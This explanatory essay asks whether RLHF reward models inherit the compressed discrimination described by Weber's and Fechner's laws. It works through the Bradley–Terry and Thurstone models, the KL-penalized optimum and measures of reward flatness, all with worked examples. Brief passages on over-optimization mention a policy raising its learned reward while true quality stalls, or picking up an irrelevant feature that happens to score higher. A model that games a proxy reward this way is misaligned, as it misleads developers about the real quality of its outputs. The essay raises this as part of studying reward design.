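# Do reward models inherit the compressed discrimination of human perception?

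## How a reward model is trained, and why its scores might flatten

A reward model is trained on judgments of outputs to give each output a single score. Developers of large language models use one when they want better summaries or more helpful answers but cannot write a formula for "better". People compare outputs, the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It depends on people's ability to tell two things apart, which psychologists have measured for more than a century. One of their oldest findings, Weber's law, is that the larger two magnitudes are, the more they must differ before people notice. If quality behaves somewhat like weight or brightness, judges will distinguish good outputs less finely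 than poor ones, and scores learned from their comparisons may flatten where quality is high.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a language model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a courteous apology with an explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests saying "you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it. Almost any judge will pick the courteous answer. Suppose there is also a third answer, equally courteous, with a clearer explanation and a more realistic deadline. A careful reader could say why it is better, but a hundred judges choosing between the two courteous answers might well split 55 to 45. Because the reward model is trained only on the votes, it will score the rude answer far below the courteous ones and score the two courteous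 ones close together, even if the second improvement helps the student as much as the first.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers collect votes because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is a fair reason to ask people to compare a rude answer with a courteous one, but it leaves open how well they do when both answers are good.

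### From votes to scores

Training starts with a prompt and two outputs sampled from a language model, which a judge compares. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training, so "slightly better" and "much better" get the same label. The reward model can then learn the size of a difference only from how often judges prefer one sort of output to another. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, was one exception. Its developers added a margin to the training formula that grew with the strength of the preference, but Lambert notes that they dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with scale.

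Judges can also rank several outputs at once. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) showed labelers four to nine outputs per prompt and broke each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs, including the pair formed by the two highest-ranked outputs.

The reward model itself usually begins as a language model. Developers take off the layer that predicts the next word and attach a small linear one, which turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and output into one number. Write r(A) for the number it gives to output A. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts a pair of such numbers into a predicted vote:

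P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Under this formula, the gap r(A) − r(B) equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A. Predictions depend only on the gap, so adding five to every score changes none of them. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their scores so that the answers written by their own labelers averaged zero. A score of 2 means nothing without another score to compare it with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

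Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a judge perceives each output's true reward plus a random error and picks the output with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and all follow the same bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula gives the exact probability that the judge picks one output over another. Because the errors have the same spread for every output, that spread sets the unit of the scores. If judges find good outputs harder to tell apart, the formula can represent the extra difficulty only as a smaller gap between the outputs' scores. Zeng and colleagues note that choice models of this family were first used to describe how people discriminate between perceptual stimuli.

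Training adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the votes. For each vote the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

A reward model is trained by ordinary logistic regression on score differences. If two outputs have equal scores, the loss is 0.69 whichever one the judge votes for. If A leads by 1.1, the loss is 0.29 for a vote for A and 1.39 for a vote for B, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a share v of the votes goes to A, the average loss falls as A's lead widens until the model's predicted share for A reaches v, then rises. The minimum is at a gap of log(v / (1 − v)).

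| Share of votes for A | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 100% | no finite value |

A 75% vote thus corresponds to a gap of 1.1 and a 55% vote to a gap of 0.2, less than a fifth as much. In the last row, where every judge prefers the courteous answer to the rude one, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so only the limits of training stop the gap from growing. Lambert reports that training usually makes a single pass through the data. For the two courteous answers, by contrast, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.2.

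In real data, a given pair may have only one vote, which can't show a 55% split. The network gives similar outputs similar scores, so training pools the votes from many similar pairs. The vote share in the table is best read as the share among comparisons the network treats as similar.

The rate at which judges agree with one another differs from the share who vote for the preferred response. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two judges agree when both choose A or both choose B, so if every pair were equally hard, that rate would imply a vote of about 84 to 16 and a score gap of 1.6. But pairs vary in difficulty, and the average can combine a large group of easy comparisons with a group of near coin tosses.

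A vote can also be close when judges easily see the difference between two options. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, includes one comparison that they picked out as hard. The post is by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. The first summary reports doubts about trying on dresses that she never quite expressed. The second is accurate, but it reduces the post to a fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three the second. The summaries are plainly different, and the researchers attribute the split to the first covering more and the second getting its facts right.

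A 4–3 split between two answers trains the reward model toward a score gap of about 0.3, whatever caused the split. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling votes from different people does not recover a neutral "human preference", since the resulting score also depends on whose comparisons were included and how the loss combined them. If 55 judges firmly want brevity and 45 firmly want detail, the reward model learns the same gap of 0.2 as it would from a hundred judges who were all close to guessing. Of these two cases, only the near-guessing looks like the weak discrimination that psychophysics studies.

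The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, so that someone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. It further assumes that only score differences matter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, says that both assumptions fail in practice. So even the best single-number scores that training could find may fit the votes only roughly.

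### From scores to better outputs

Developers put the finished reward model to work in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-n: sample n outputs to the same prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. If four outputs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first, and would see it just the same if the scores were 0.52, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49. Only the order counts. The policy itself does not change, and Lambert notes that chat services often use related techniques in "Pro" tiers that spend extra computation on each query. (A close relative, rejection sampling, goes one step further and trains the model on the winning outputs.)

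Stiennon and colleagues describe best-of-n as a mild form of optimization and quantify it with KL divergence, which here measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from that of the model's unaided outputs. For best-of-n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 1.2 when choosing among 8 summaries and 5.2 when choosing among 512, so sampling 64 times as many summaries increases the divergence by a factor of a little over four.

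The other way is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely next time. Left to itself this process can drift a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models in which labelers picked the best of four outputs, replaced the plain reward with

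R(y) = r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy produces output y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy, the version training starts from. The logarithm's average over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence between the two, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps it close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are most reliable. Outside that region, training can keep raising the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimization. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems use a penalty of this type as of 2026.

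The penalized problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. The aim is to make the average reward minus β times the KL divergence as large as possible. Dividing by −β turns this into making the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β as small as possible. The term r/β can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). Those products no longer sum to one, so divide them by their total, Z. What remains to be minimized is the KL divergence between the policy and this reweighted reference, plus a constant that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

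π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Each output's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When two outputs are compared, Z cancels, and the odds between them are multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. The size of the gap therefore matters here, unlike in best-of-n, and it matters more when β is smaller. With β equal to 1, the 55% vote, a gap of 0.2, multiplies the odds in favour of the better output by 1.2, and the 75% vote, a gap of about 1.1, multiplies them by 3. Stiennon and colleagues used values of β between 0.05 and 0.35. At 0.35 the two factors are about 1.8 and 23, and at 0.05 they are about 55 and 3.5 billion.

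No trained policy reaches this solution exactly. Computing Z would require summing over every possible output, so developers approximate the optimum with algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improve the policy in small steps on sampled outputs. In practice, lowering β still lets the policy move further from its starting point. When Stiennon and colleagues used the same starting model and reward model but lowered β from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.05, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose from 3.8 to 9.4 to 19.0.

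### The argument in four premises

The suspicion that human perception leaves its mark on all this can now take the form of an explicit argument:

1. People discriminate less finely among good outputs than among poor ones.
2. A reward model reproduces the discriminability in its labels.
3. So its reward is flatter at the top of the quality range.
4. Flatness there weakens optimization or sends it in the wrong direction.

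In the example of the student's email, judges split 55 to 45 over the two courteous answers, so training fits a reward gap of 0.2. Because the better answer gets hardly more reward than the other, training pushes the policy only weakly towards writing it, or the policy picks up some irrelevant feature that happens to score higher. "Flatter" in premise 3 is imprecise, because it could mean a shallow slope, a small spread of scores or a poor ranking, which are different faults. Each of the four premises still needs to be tested separately.

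## What Weber, Fechner and Thurstone measured

The premise that people discriminate less finely among good outputs seems plausible because of psychophysics, the study of how physical magnitudes relate to what people perceive. Psychophysicists have worked mostly with weights, lights, tones and tastes, which can be measured with instruments, without relying on anyone's judgment. They have asked how large a difference must be before people notice it, and how strong the resulting sensation is. The answers to these two questions are easy to confuse, and the argument about reward models depends on keeping them separate.

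### The just-noticeable difference

An experimenter hands a volunteer two cylinders, one of 100 grams and one slightly heavier, and the volunteer must say which is heavier. When the difference is tiny, the volunteer is guessing and gets about half the answers right, but when it is large, nearly all are right. In between, the share of correct answers rises gradually, because the same person lifting the same two cylinders does not always give the same answer. Since there is no point at which the difference suddenly becomes noticeable, the experimenter has to choose a threshold, usually 75% correct, which is halfway between guessing and certainty. The weight difference that produces this score is called the just-noticeable difference, or JND. To find it, the experimenter repeats a fixed set of comparisons many times, plots the share of correct answers against the weight difference, and reads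 off the difference at 75%.

Ernst Heinrich Weber, a German physiologist, reported in 1834 that people's ability to tell two stimuli apart depends on the ratio between them. Someone who can only just tell 105 grams from 100 will need 210 to tell from 200. As a formula,

ΔI = kI

where I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the JND at that intensity, and k is the Weber fraction, 5% in this example. Algom (2021), in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, points out that Weber made rather little of this, discussing it briefly towards the end of two long monographs. It was his former student Gustav Fechner who wrote the formula down and called it a law.

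Weber's law is approximate. The Weber fraction often changes at low intensities, and Fechner allowed for a correction in which the JND is proportional to the intensity plus a constant. Human vision follows the law closely in daylight, departs from it at twilight and does not follow it at all in near darkness, where the observer's own neural noise sets the limit. For some attributes, the law is slightly off even in the middle of the range. Algom describes a more general formula, ΔI = kI^g, where g is typically between 0.5 and 1, and Weber's law is the case where g equals 1. For the intensity of sounds, g is about 0.8 to 0.9, which psychologists call the "near miss". With g at 0.85, making a sound a hundred times as intense raises the JND about fiftyfold. The argument about reward models requires only that the JND grow with magnitude, not that it be strictly proportional.

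Weber's law applies to quality only if quality is a magnitude that people have to sense, like the number of dots in a cloud seen at a glance. The law doesn't apply to written numbers, because any child can tell 3 from 4. Algom criticizes a study that reported a Weber fraction of 8% for natural numbers, which would mean that the nearest larger number anyone can distinguish from 200 is 216. A judge who can check that one program passes 200 tests and another passes 201 is also comparing numbers directly, so Weber's law doesn't apply to that judgment.

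If judges perceive quality as an accumulation of merits, the best outputs have the largest magnitudes, and Weber's law implies coarse discrimination among them. If judges instead perceive errors, the best outputs have the smallest magnitudes, and the law implies fine discrimination among them, because one error is easier to tell from two than 21 are from 22. The law therefore gives premise 1 no support until someone has shown that judges treat good outputs as having more of something.

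### From thresholds to sensations

Weber's formula is in grams on both sides and, as Algom emphasizes, contains no term for what the person feels. The volunteer only reports which cylinder is heavier. Fechner wanted to measure the feeling itself, using the JND as the unit. He explained in 1887 that once we have found a number of parts to be equal, any one of them can serve as the unit for measuring the whole. If every JND is an equal step of sensation, the strength of a sensation is the number of JNDs between it and some starting point.

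The logarithm follows in a few lines. Start from an intensity I₀. One JND higher is I₀(1 + k), two JNDs higher is I₀(1 + k)², and n JNDs higher is I₀(1 + k)ⁿ. Setting this equal to I and solving for n gives

n = log(I / I₀) / log(1 + k)

so sensation grows as the logarithm of intensity, which is Fechner's law. With a Weber fraction of 5%, going from 100 grams to 200 takes about 14 steps, while going from 200 to 300 takes only 8. Equal steps in grams yield smaller and smaller steps in sensation, which is what compression means.

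Fechner's derivation adds to Weber's law the assumption that all JNDs are equal steps of sensation. The weight-lifting data don't establish this. The JND at 400 grams might feel like a much bigger step than the JND at 100 grams, even though people detect both 75% of the time. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927) that Fechner's law could hold for observers who never made a mistake, since one could test it by asking them to pick out stimuli that look equally far apart. Weber's law could not exist for such observers, because it describes how often people confuse one stimulus with another. Algom likewise holds that each law can be true while the other is false, and he would like psychologists to stop speaking of "the Weber–Fechner law".

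The mathematical psychologists Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that Fechner's derivations of the logarithmic law are valid and that his critics misread him, though they blame much of the misreading on his own exposition. Even if the derivations are valid, they aren't evidence that a sum of JNDs corresponds to how strong something feels.

In the 1950s S. S. Stevens tried to measure sensation directly by asking volunteers to give a number for how strong a light or tone seemed. Their average ratings followed a power law rather than a logarithm. Rated strength was proportional to I^b, where I is the stimulus intensity and the exponent b depends on the attribute. Stevens summed this up as "equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios", whereas under Fechner's law equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation differences.

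The exponents vary widely. For the brightness of a small target, b is 0.33, so doubling the light raises the rating by about a quarter. For an electric shock to the fingertips it is 3.5, so doubling the current multiplies the rating by eleven. For lifted weights it is about 1.45, so 200 grams is rated 2.7 times as heavy as 100. This makes it hard to infer flat sensation from coarse discrimination, because Weber found that the JND for weight grows with magnitude, yet rated heaviness grows faster than the weight does.

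Stevens thought his data refuted Fechner, but ratings have problems too. If people used numbers literally, and judged tone A three times as loud as tone B and B twice as loud as tone C, they would judge A six times as loud as C. Experiments show that they don't. Averaging ratings over many people also hides large differences between them. By the 1960s, psychologists had two ways of measuring sensation that gave different answers, and no agreed way to choose between them.

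### Comparisons without a physical scale

Helpfulness, unlike weight, has no physical scale. Thurstone faced the same difficulty with handwriting, children's drawings and school compositions, and his solution is the direct ancestor of the formula used to train reward models. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also from 1927, proposes that a judge's impression of a specimen's excellence varies from one look to the next. Thurstone called the spread of these impressions the discriminal dispersion. It might be small for legible, conventional handwriting and large for handwriting that is elegant but eccentric. When comparing two specimens, the judge picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment.

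Suppose the impressions of specimen i follow a bell curve with average μi and dispersion σi, and those of j another with μj and σj. If the two impressions are uncorrelated, their difference also follows a bell curve, with average μi − μj and variance σi² + σj². The judge prefers i whenever that difference is positive. In the modern notation of Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, the probability is

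P(i over j) = Φ( (μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It equals 50% when x is 0 and 75% when x is about 0.67.

The full version adds a term for the correlation between the two impressions. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast makes it negative, since an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. Thurstone thought it safe to set the correlation to zero for complicated things like handwriting.

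Thurstone noted that each law relates two of three quantities: physical magnitude (such as weight in grams), psychological scale value, and the rate at which people confuse two stimuli. Weber's law relates magnitude to confusion, and Fechner's law relates magnitude to scale value. The law of comparative judgment relates confusion to scale value. Because it leaves out magnitude, it gives no basis for calling a judgment correct or incorrect, only more or less common. A developer who has only preference votes is in the same position, and would need a separate measure of quality to show that the resulting scale is compressed relative to quality.

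The simplest form of the law, which Thurstone labelled Case V, makes all the dispersions equal. Their common size is the unit of measurement, and the distance between two specimens depends only on the vote. A 75% vote puts them 0.95 dispersions apart. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same construction but uses a slightly different curve for the errors. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, remark that in practice the two fitted models are usually very similar. If one step on the scale gives a 75% vote, two steps give 91% in Case V and 90% under Bradley–Terry, and three steps give 98% and 96%. The formulas differ mainly where the votes are nearly unanimous.

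Both formulas share the assumption of equal dispersions, and Thurstone was wary of it. He accepted Case V for "rather coarse scaling". In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone imagines three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. Judges agree closely about A, less closely about B and least about C, and each dispersion is one and a half times the one before. B lies one unit above A, and C lies one and a half units above B. The formula gives a 71% vote for B over A, and also a 71% vote for C over B:

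(B − A): 1 / √(1² + 1.5²) = 0.55

(C − B): 1.5 / √(1.5² + 2.25²) = 0.55

Scaling these votes by Case V gives two equal steps, although the step from B to C is 50% larger than the step from A to B. When dispersion grows with quality, a scale built from votes is therefore compressed relative to the judges' average impressions. Thurstone was willing to assume equal dispersions for lifted weights, where the cylinders look alike and careful experimenters even keep them at the same temperature. He thought equal dispersions "hardly likely" for English compositions, which resemble a chatbot's answers more closely than weights do.

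Thurstone also wrote that a bell curve is a safe assumption for a whole group of judges as long as the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. A group whose members divide 55 to 45 over whether they prefer brevity or detail is split in this way, so its "dispersion" would reflect differences in taste.

### Compressed sensation or growing noise

Weber's law can arise from at least two different mechanisms. In Fechner's account, sensation grows as the logarithm of magnitude and its noise is constant, so differences at the top of the scale are hard to notice because the sensations are close together. In the other, sensation grows in proportion to magnitude, but the noise grows too. Large differences then feel large even at the top of the scale, but each impression varies so much that the judge often gets the order wrong.

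If the dispersion is 10% of magnitude, a stimulus of 100 has a dispersion of 10 and one of 110 has a dispersion of 11. Thurstone's formula then gives Φ(10 / √(10² + 11²)) = Φ(0.67), or 75% correct. For stimuli of 1,000 and 1,100, the difference and both dispersions are ten times as large, so the result is again 75%. The JND is therefore about 10% of magnitude at every level, which is Weber's law. Replacing each magnitude with its natural logarithm and holding the dispersion at 0.1 gives Φ(0.0953 / 0.1414) for 100 and 110, which is also Φ(0.67).

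| Stimuli compared | Correct with linear sensation and noise at 10% of magnitude | Correct with logarithmic sensation and constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 110 | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 and 1,100 | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 and 1,010 | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| 100 and 120 | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| 100 and 150 | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The results nearly agree because a judge's choice depends only on which of two impressions is larger, and taking the logarithm of both never changes which is larger. Noise that multiplies each impression by a random factor adds a random amount on the logarithmic scale, and the spread of that amount is the same at every level. Linear sensation with multiplicative noise is therefore the same model as logarithmic sensation with additive noise. The last decimal places in the table differ only because the example uses bell curves on both scales.

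Assuming that impressions follow a bell curve on only one scale would, in principle, distinguish the two mechanisms. Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing that gives impressions a bell curve, and he argued that only one shape of curve would fit the data consistently. In practice, the two mechanisms' predictions are very hard to tell apart. For stimuli of 100 and 120 they differ by about 0.15 of a percentage point, and it would take more than 100,000 votes on that one pair to reduce the sampling error to half that difference.

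Comparisons can reveal a single item that is unusually ambiguous for its level of quality. In another of Thurstone's examples, B and C have the same average excellence, well above A's, but B is easy to judge and C is hard. Judges split evenly between B and C, but prefer B to A perhaps 90 or 95% of the time and C to A only 70 or 80%. No scale with constant noise can reproduce this, because the tie would give B and C equal scores and therefore equal win rates against A. However, the worry about reward models concerns noise that rises smoothly with quality, which votes cannot distinguish from compression.

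Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, put the ambiguity in general form and use it to reconcile Fechner's critics with Weber's law. Let μ(s) be the average internal response to a stimulus of magnitude s, and σ(s) the spread of that response. People's sensitivity to a small change in the stimulus is then

D(s) = |μ′(s)| / σ(s)

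which is the rate at which the average response changes, divided by the noise. Weber's law holds when D(s) is proportional to 1/s. Pick any smoothly rising μ(s) at all, make the noise proportional to s·μ′(s), and Weber's law follows. A logarithmic response requires constant noise, and a linear response requires noise proportional to s. A third possibility, with a squared logarithm for the average, fits the way neurons fire when their spike counts vary at random around a given rate.

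Discrimination alone can't decide among these, so Zhou and colleagues propose using Stevens's ratings as well. They assume that a rating reflects only the average response, whereas discrimination depends on both the average and the noise. If ratings follow a power law, so that μ(s) = s^b, then the noise must also be proportional to s^b, and therefore to the average response, whatever the exponent. Heaviness can then rise faster than weight while the JND in grams also rises, so Weber and Stevens can both be right.

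Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and the loudness of two kinds of sound. For each, they combined published discrimination thresholds with a rule for noise drawn from recordings of neurons, then calculated the expected average ratings. The curves matched the ratings well in all five cases, and better than curves that assumed constant noise. The match is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been, because they tuned three parameters to the ratings. They also cite older work by Green and Luce, who asked listeners to rate the loudness of a tone. The spread of the ratings divided by their average stayed nearly constant over a wide range of intensities. Noise that grows with intensity would produce this pattern, and finding it required no fitting.

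For several senses, noise that grows with the stimulus seems to explain Weber's law better than a purely logarithmic sensation does. The framework assumes that the stimulus varies along one continuous dimension, whereas an answer to a student's question varies along many at once. It also assumes that observers make the best possible use of their noisy impressions and that ratings reflect the average impression.

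Asking judges how much better one output is than another may help less than hoped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when people compare stimuli they can easily tell apart, the difference they perceive reflects their sensitivity summed over the range between the two stimuli, much as Fechner supposed. Under Weber's law that sum is logarithmic whichever mechanism is at work. If they are right, "slightly better" and "much better" would add no information about the underlying response beyond what simple votes provide, and only ratings of single outputs could add any. They leave this for further experiments.

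Whether these findings carry over from tones to text depends partly on where the noise comes from. Algom considers the possibility that Weber's law comes from physics, since larger physical quantities tend to fluctuate more and the senses may simply register the fluctuation. That would give no reason to expect the law to hold for the quality of an email. In *Perceptual sensitivity is explained by optimization for ecological tasks*, Saddler, Dau and McDermott (2026) trained a computational model to recognize and locate everyday sounds, then measured 1,632 discrimination thresholds from its internal representations. The thresholds closely matched those of human listeners on the same tests. The researchers conclude that such limits come from representations shaped by useful tasks, rather than from noise intrinsic to neurons. By that reasoning, people would be bad at telling good outputs apart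 if they had seldom needed to.

The noise also depends on the range of stimuli and the task. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people estimated or compared numbers of items, and their imprecision grew with the range of numbers in the experiment, though less than proportionally. The growth differed between estimating and comparing. A judge who sees only good outputs might therefore become more precise than one who sees both good and terrible ones, so quality probably has no single fixed Weber fraction.

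### Seeing a difference and caring about it

People can also see a difference clearly yet attach little value to it. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of money grows as the logarithm of a person's wealth. A gain of £100 then matters a great deal to someone who has £1,000 and hardly at all to someone who has £1 million, although both can read the figure on a bank statement. Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal value. Bernoulli's formula is identical to Fechner's (*Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory*, 2014). But Masin, Zudini and Antonelli (2009), in *Early Alternative Derivations of Fechner's Law*, show that Bernoulli derived it without relying on Weber's law, a century before Weber's experiments. His derivation does not involve a threshold of perception.

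Diminishing value affects votes differently from poor discrimination. Judges who see that one answer is better, care only slightly, and have nothing else to weigh will all choose it, however small the improvement. Votes move towards 50–50 only if something else affects the decision. The better answer may be longer, for instance, and a judge may not think the improvement worth the extra reading. A judge's sense of value may also be noisy. Polania (2019) describes a line of research in which the brain infers subjective values much as it infers percepts, from limited information and prior experience. If value is logarithmic and its noise is constant, the vote shares are again those in the right-hand column of the table.

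Preference votes alone therefore can't show whether judges missed a difference or noticed it and didn't care, but asking them a factual question can. In the earlier example, judges split 55 to 45 over two courteous answers to the student. Researchers could ask the same judges which answer gives the more realistic deadline. If 95% identify it, they noticed the improvement but did not care much about it, and a small gap in reward fairly reflects what they want. If only 55% identify it, they mostly missed the improvement, and the small gap undervalues a change that would have helped the student.

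## What a reward score measures

A reward model learns only from how often judges prefer one output to another, so the meaning of a "flat" reward is less obvious than it seems.

### The unit of the score

A Bradley–Terry score measures discriminability. When 75% of votes favor one output over another, the difference counts as one just-noticeable difference (JND), and the scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1. This gap is the same whether both outputs are bad or good, so the score increases linearly with the number of JNDs by construction.

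The unit of a reward score depends on who is judging, because the gap between two scores is measured relative to the size of the judges' errors. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called the unit of such a scale "frankly subjective". Both *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derive the Bradley–Terry formula by fixing the scale of the judges' errors at one. If a careful team of judges splits 90 to 10 over two answers, the fitted gap is 2.2. A hurried team with twice as much noise would split 75 to 25 over the same answers, and the gap would be 1.1.

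Noise that is the same for all outputs does little harm, because developers can compensate for it. If the noise halves every gap in reward, halving the coefficient on the KL penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes the same point about direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on votes without a separate reward model. Its one coefficient is the KL coefficient divided by the annotators' noise, so developers can't separate the two from the votes alone. Developers can't compensate in this way for noise that grows with quality. A single coefficient applies to every output, so no setting of it can restore the gaps between the best outputs without inflating those between the worst.

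"Flatter at the top" therefore has meaning only against a quality scale, a measure of quality obtained independently of the comparisons. For computer programs, the scale might be the number of tests passed, and for translations, the number of errors that experts mark. The choice of scale matters because a reward that flattens against the number of tests passed may be a straight line against its logarithm. Anyone who claims a reward is compressed has to say what counts as an equal step in quality, and why. Passing ten more tests may be worth as much to a user when the program already passes 80 as when it passes 10, or far more if the program is useless until it passes every test.

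### Slope, spread and ranking accuracy

Given a quality scale, a reward can be flat in three senses. Slope is the reward gained per unit of quality. Spread is how much the reward varies among a policy's outputs to one prompt. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward puts in the right order. The table shows four sets of programs written for the same task, with quality measured by tests passed. In the table, slope is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, and spread is the standard deviation of the four rewards.

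| Case | Tests passed | Rewards | Slope | Spread | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Shallow slope | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Small spread | 80, 81, 82, 83 | 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Poor ranking | 60, 66, 72, 78 | 7, 6, 9, 8 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 67% |

Each fault occurs without the other two. With the shallow slope, each test passed adds half as much reward, but the programs differ more in quality, so the rewards are as far apart as before. With poor ranking, the reward rises at the normal rate overall and has the normal spread, but it puts the two weaker programs in the wrong order, and the two stronger ones as well.

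In the small-spread case the reward model is the same as in the first row, and only the programs have changed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) measures spread as "reward variance", the variance of the reward over outputs drawn from a particular policy for a particular prompt. This equals half the average squared difference in reward between two such outputs. The same reward model can therefore have a large spread for one policy and a tiny spread for another. A policy that writes only good, similar programs will have a small spread under any smooth reward. Little variation in reward among good outputs is therefore not evidence of compression until someone has checked how much the outputs vary in quality.

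Spread also depends on arbitrary units. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so Razin and colleagues normalize rewards before comparing models. Ranking accuracy stays the same because it depends only on the order of the rewards. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model can have arbitrarily low variance.

Compression alone never puts a pair of outputs in the wrong order, because the better output always scores higher if the reward rises everywhere with quality, however slowly. Sun and colleagues would therefore accept any reward that always rises with the true reward for choosing the best of several outputs. A flattened reward misranks outputs only if it also contains error, which can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one.

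### What Weber's law would do to the reward

Suppose that judges obey Weber's law on a quality scale q, and that they detect a 10% gain 75% of the time. An output of quality 1.1q must then score log 3 more than one of quality q, whatever q is:

r(1.1q) − r(q) = log 3 ≈ 1.1

A logarithm has this property, since log(1.1q) − log q is always log 1.1. The multiplier that makes the gap come out right is log 3 / log 1.1, or 11.5, so

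r(q) = 11.5 ln q

plus a constant that affects no prediction. Other curves could in principle meet the condition at exactly 10% and wobble in between. But Thurstone stated Weber's law for any fixed rate of correct discrimination, not only 75%. If every ratio of qualities produces its own constant vote, whatever the level, the logarithm is the only continuous solution.

Going from 10 to 20 on the quality scale then adds 8.0 to the reward, while going from 80 to 90 adds 1.4. The slope is 11.5/q, or 1.15 per unit of quality at 10 and 0.13 at 90. Premise 3 of the argument therefore follows in the sense of slope, since equal steps of quality add less and less reward. The result is the same whether judges' sensations are compressed or their noise grows with quality, because both produce the same votes.

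A gap of 8.0 means that about one judge in 3,000 prefers the worse output. No ordinary set of comparisons would contain enough dissenting votes to measure that directly. A developer could estimate it by adding up smaller steps, such as 10 against 11 and 11 against 12, but if most of the data pair outputs of very different quality, the votes are nearly unanimous and give only a rough estimate of the gap. A real reward model is therefore least likely to reproduce the curve exactly at its steep bottom end. The gap of 1.4 corresponds to a vote of about 80 to 20, which a few hundred comparisons can measure fairly well.

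How flat the curve looks also depends on expressing the score as r. Sun and colleagues take another form from Bradley and Terry's original paper, in which the chance of choosing an output is proportional to a positive number u, and r is the logarithm of u. Under Weber's law, u is q raised to the power 11.5, so it rises more and more steeply with quality. Since u and r predict identical votes, the flattening is a property of r rather than of the votes. The slope of r still matters to developers because they train policies on r.

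### Counting errors instead of merits

The curve r = 11.5 ln q applies if judges respond to merits. If they respond to errors instead, 10 errors against 9 are as easy to tell apart as 100 against 90, and with e errors the reward is

r = −11.5 ln e

Take a task with 100 points to get right, so that an output with q correct points has 100 − q errors.

| Improvement in correct points | Change in errors | Reward gained if judges respond to correct points | Reward gained if judges respond to errors |
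|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 90 to 80 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 40 to 50 | 60 to 50 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 50 to 60 | 50 to 40 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 80 to 90 | 20 to 10 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
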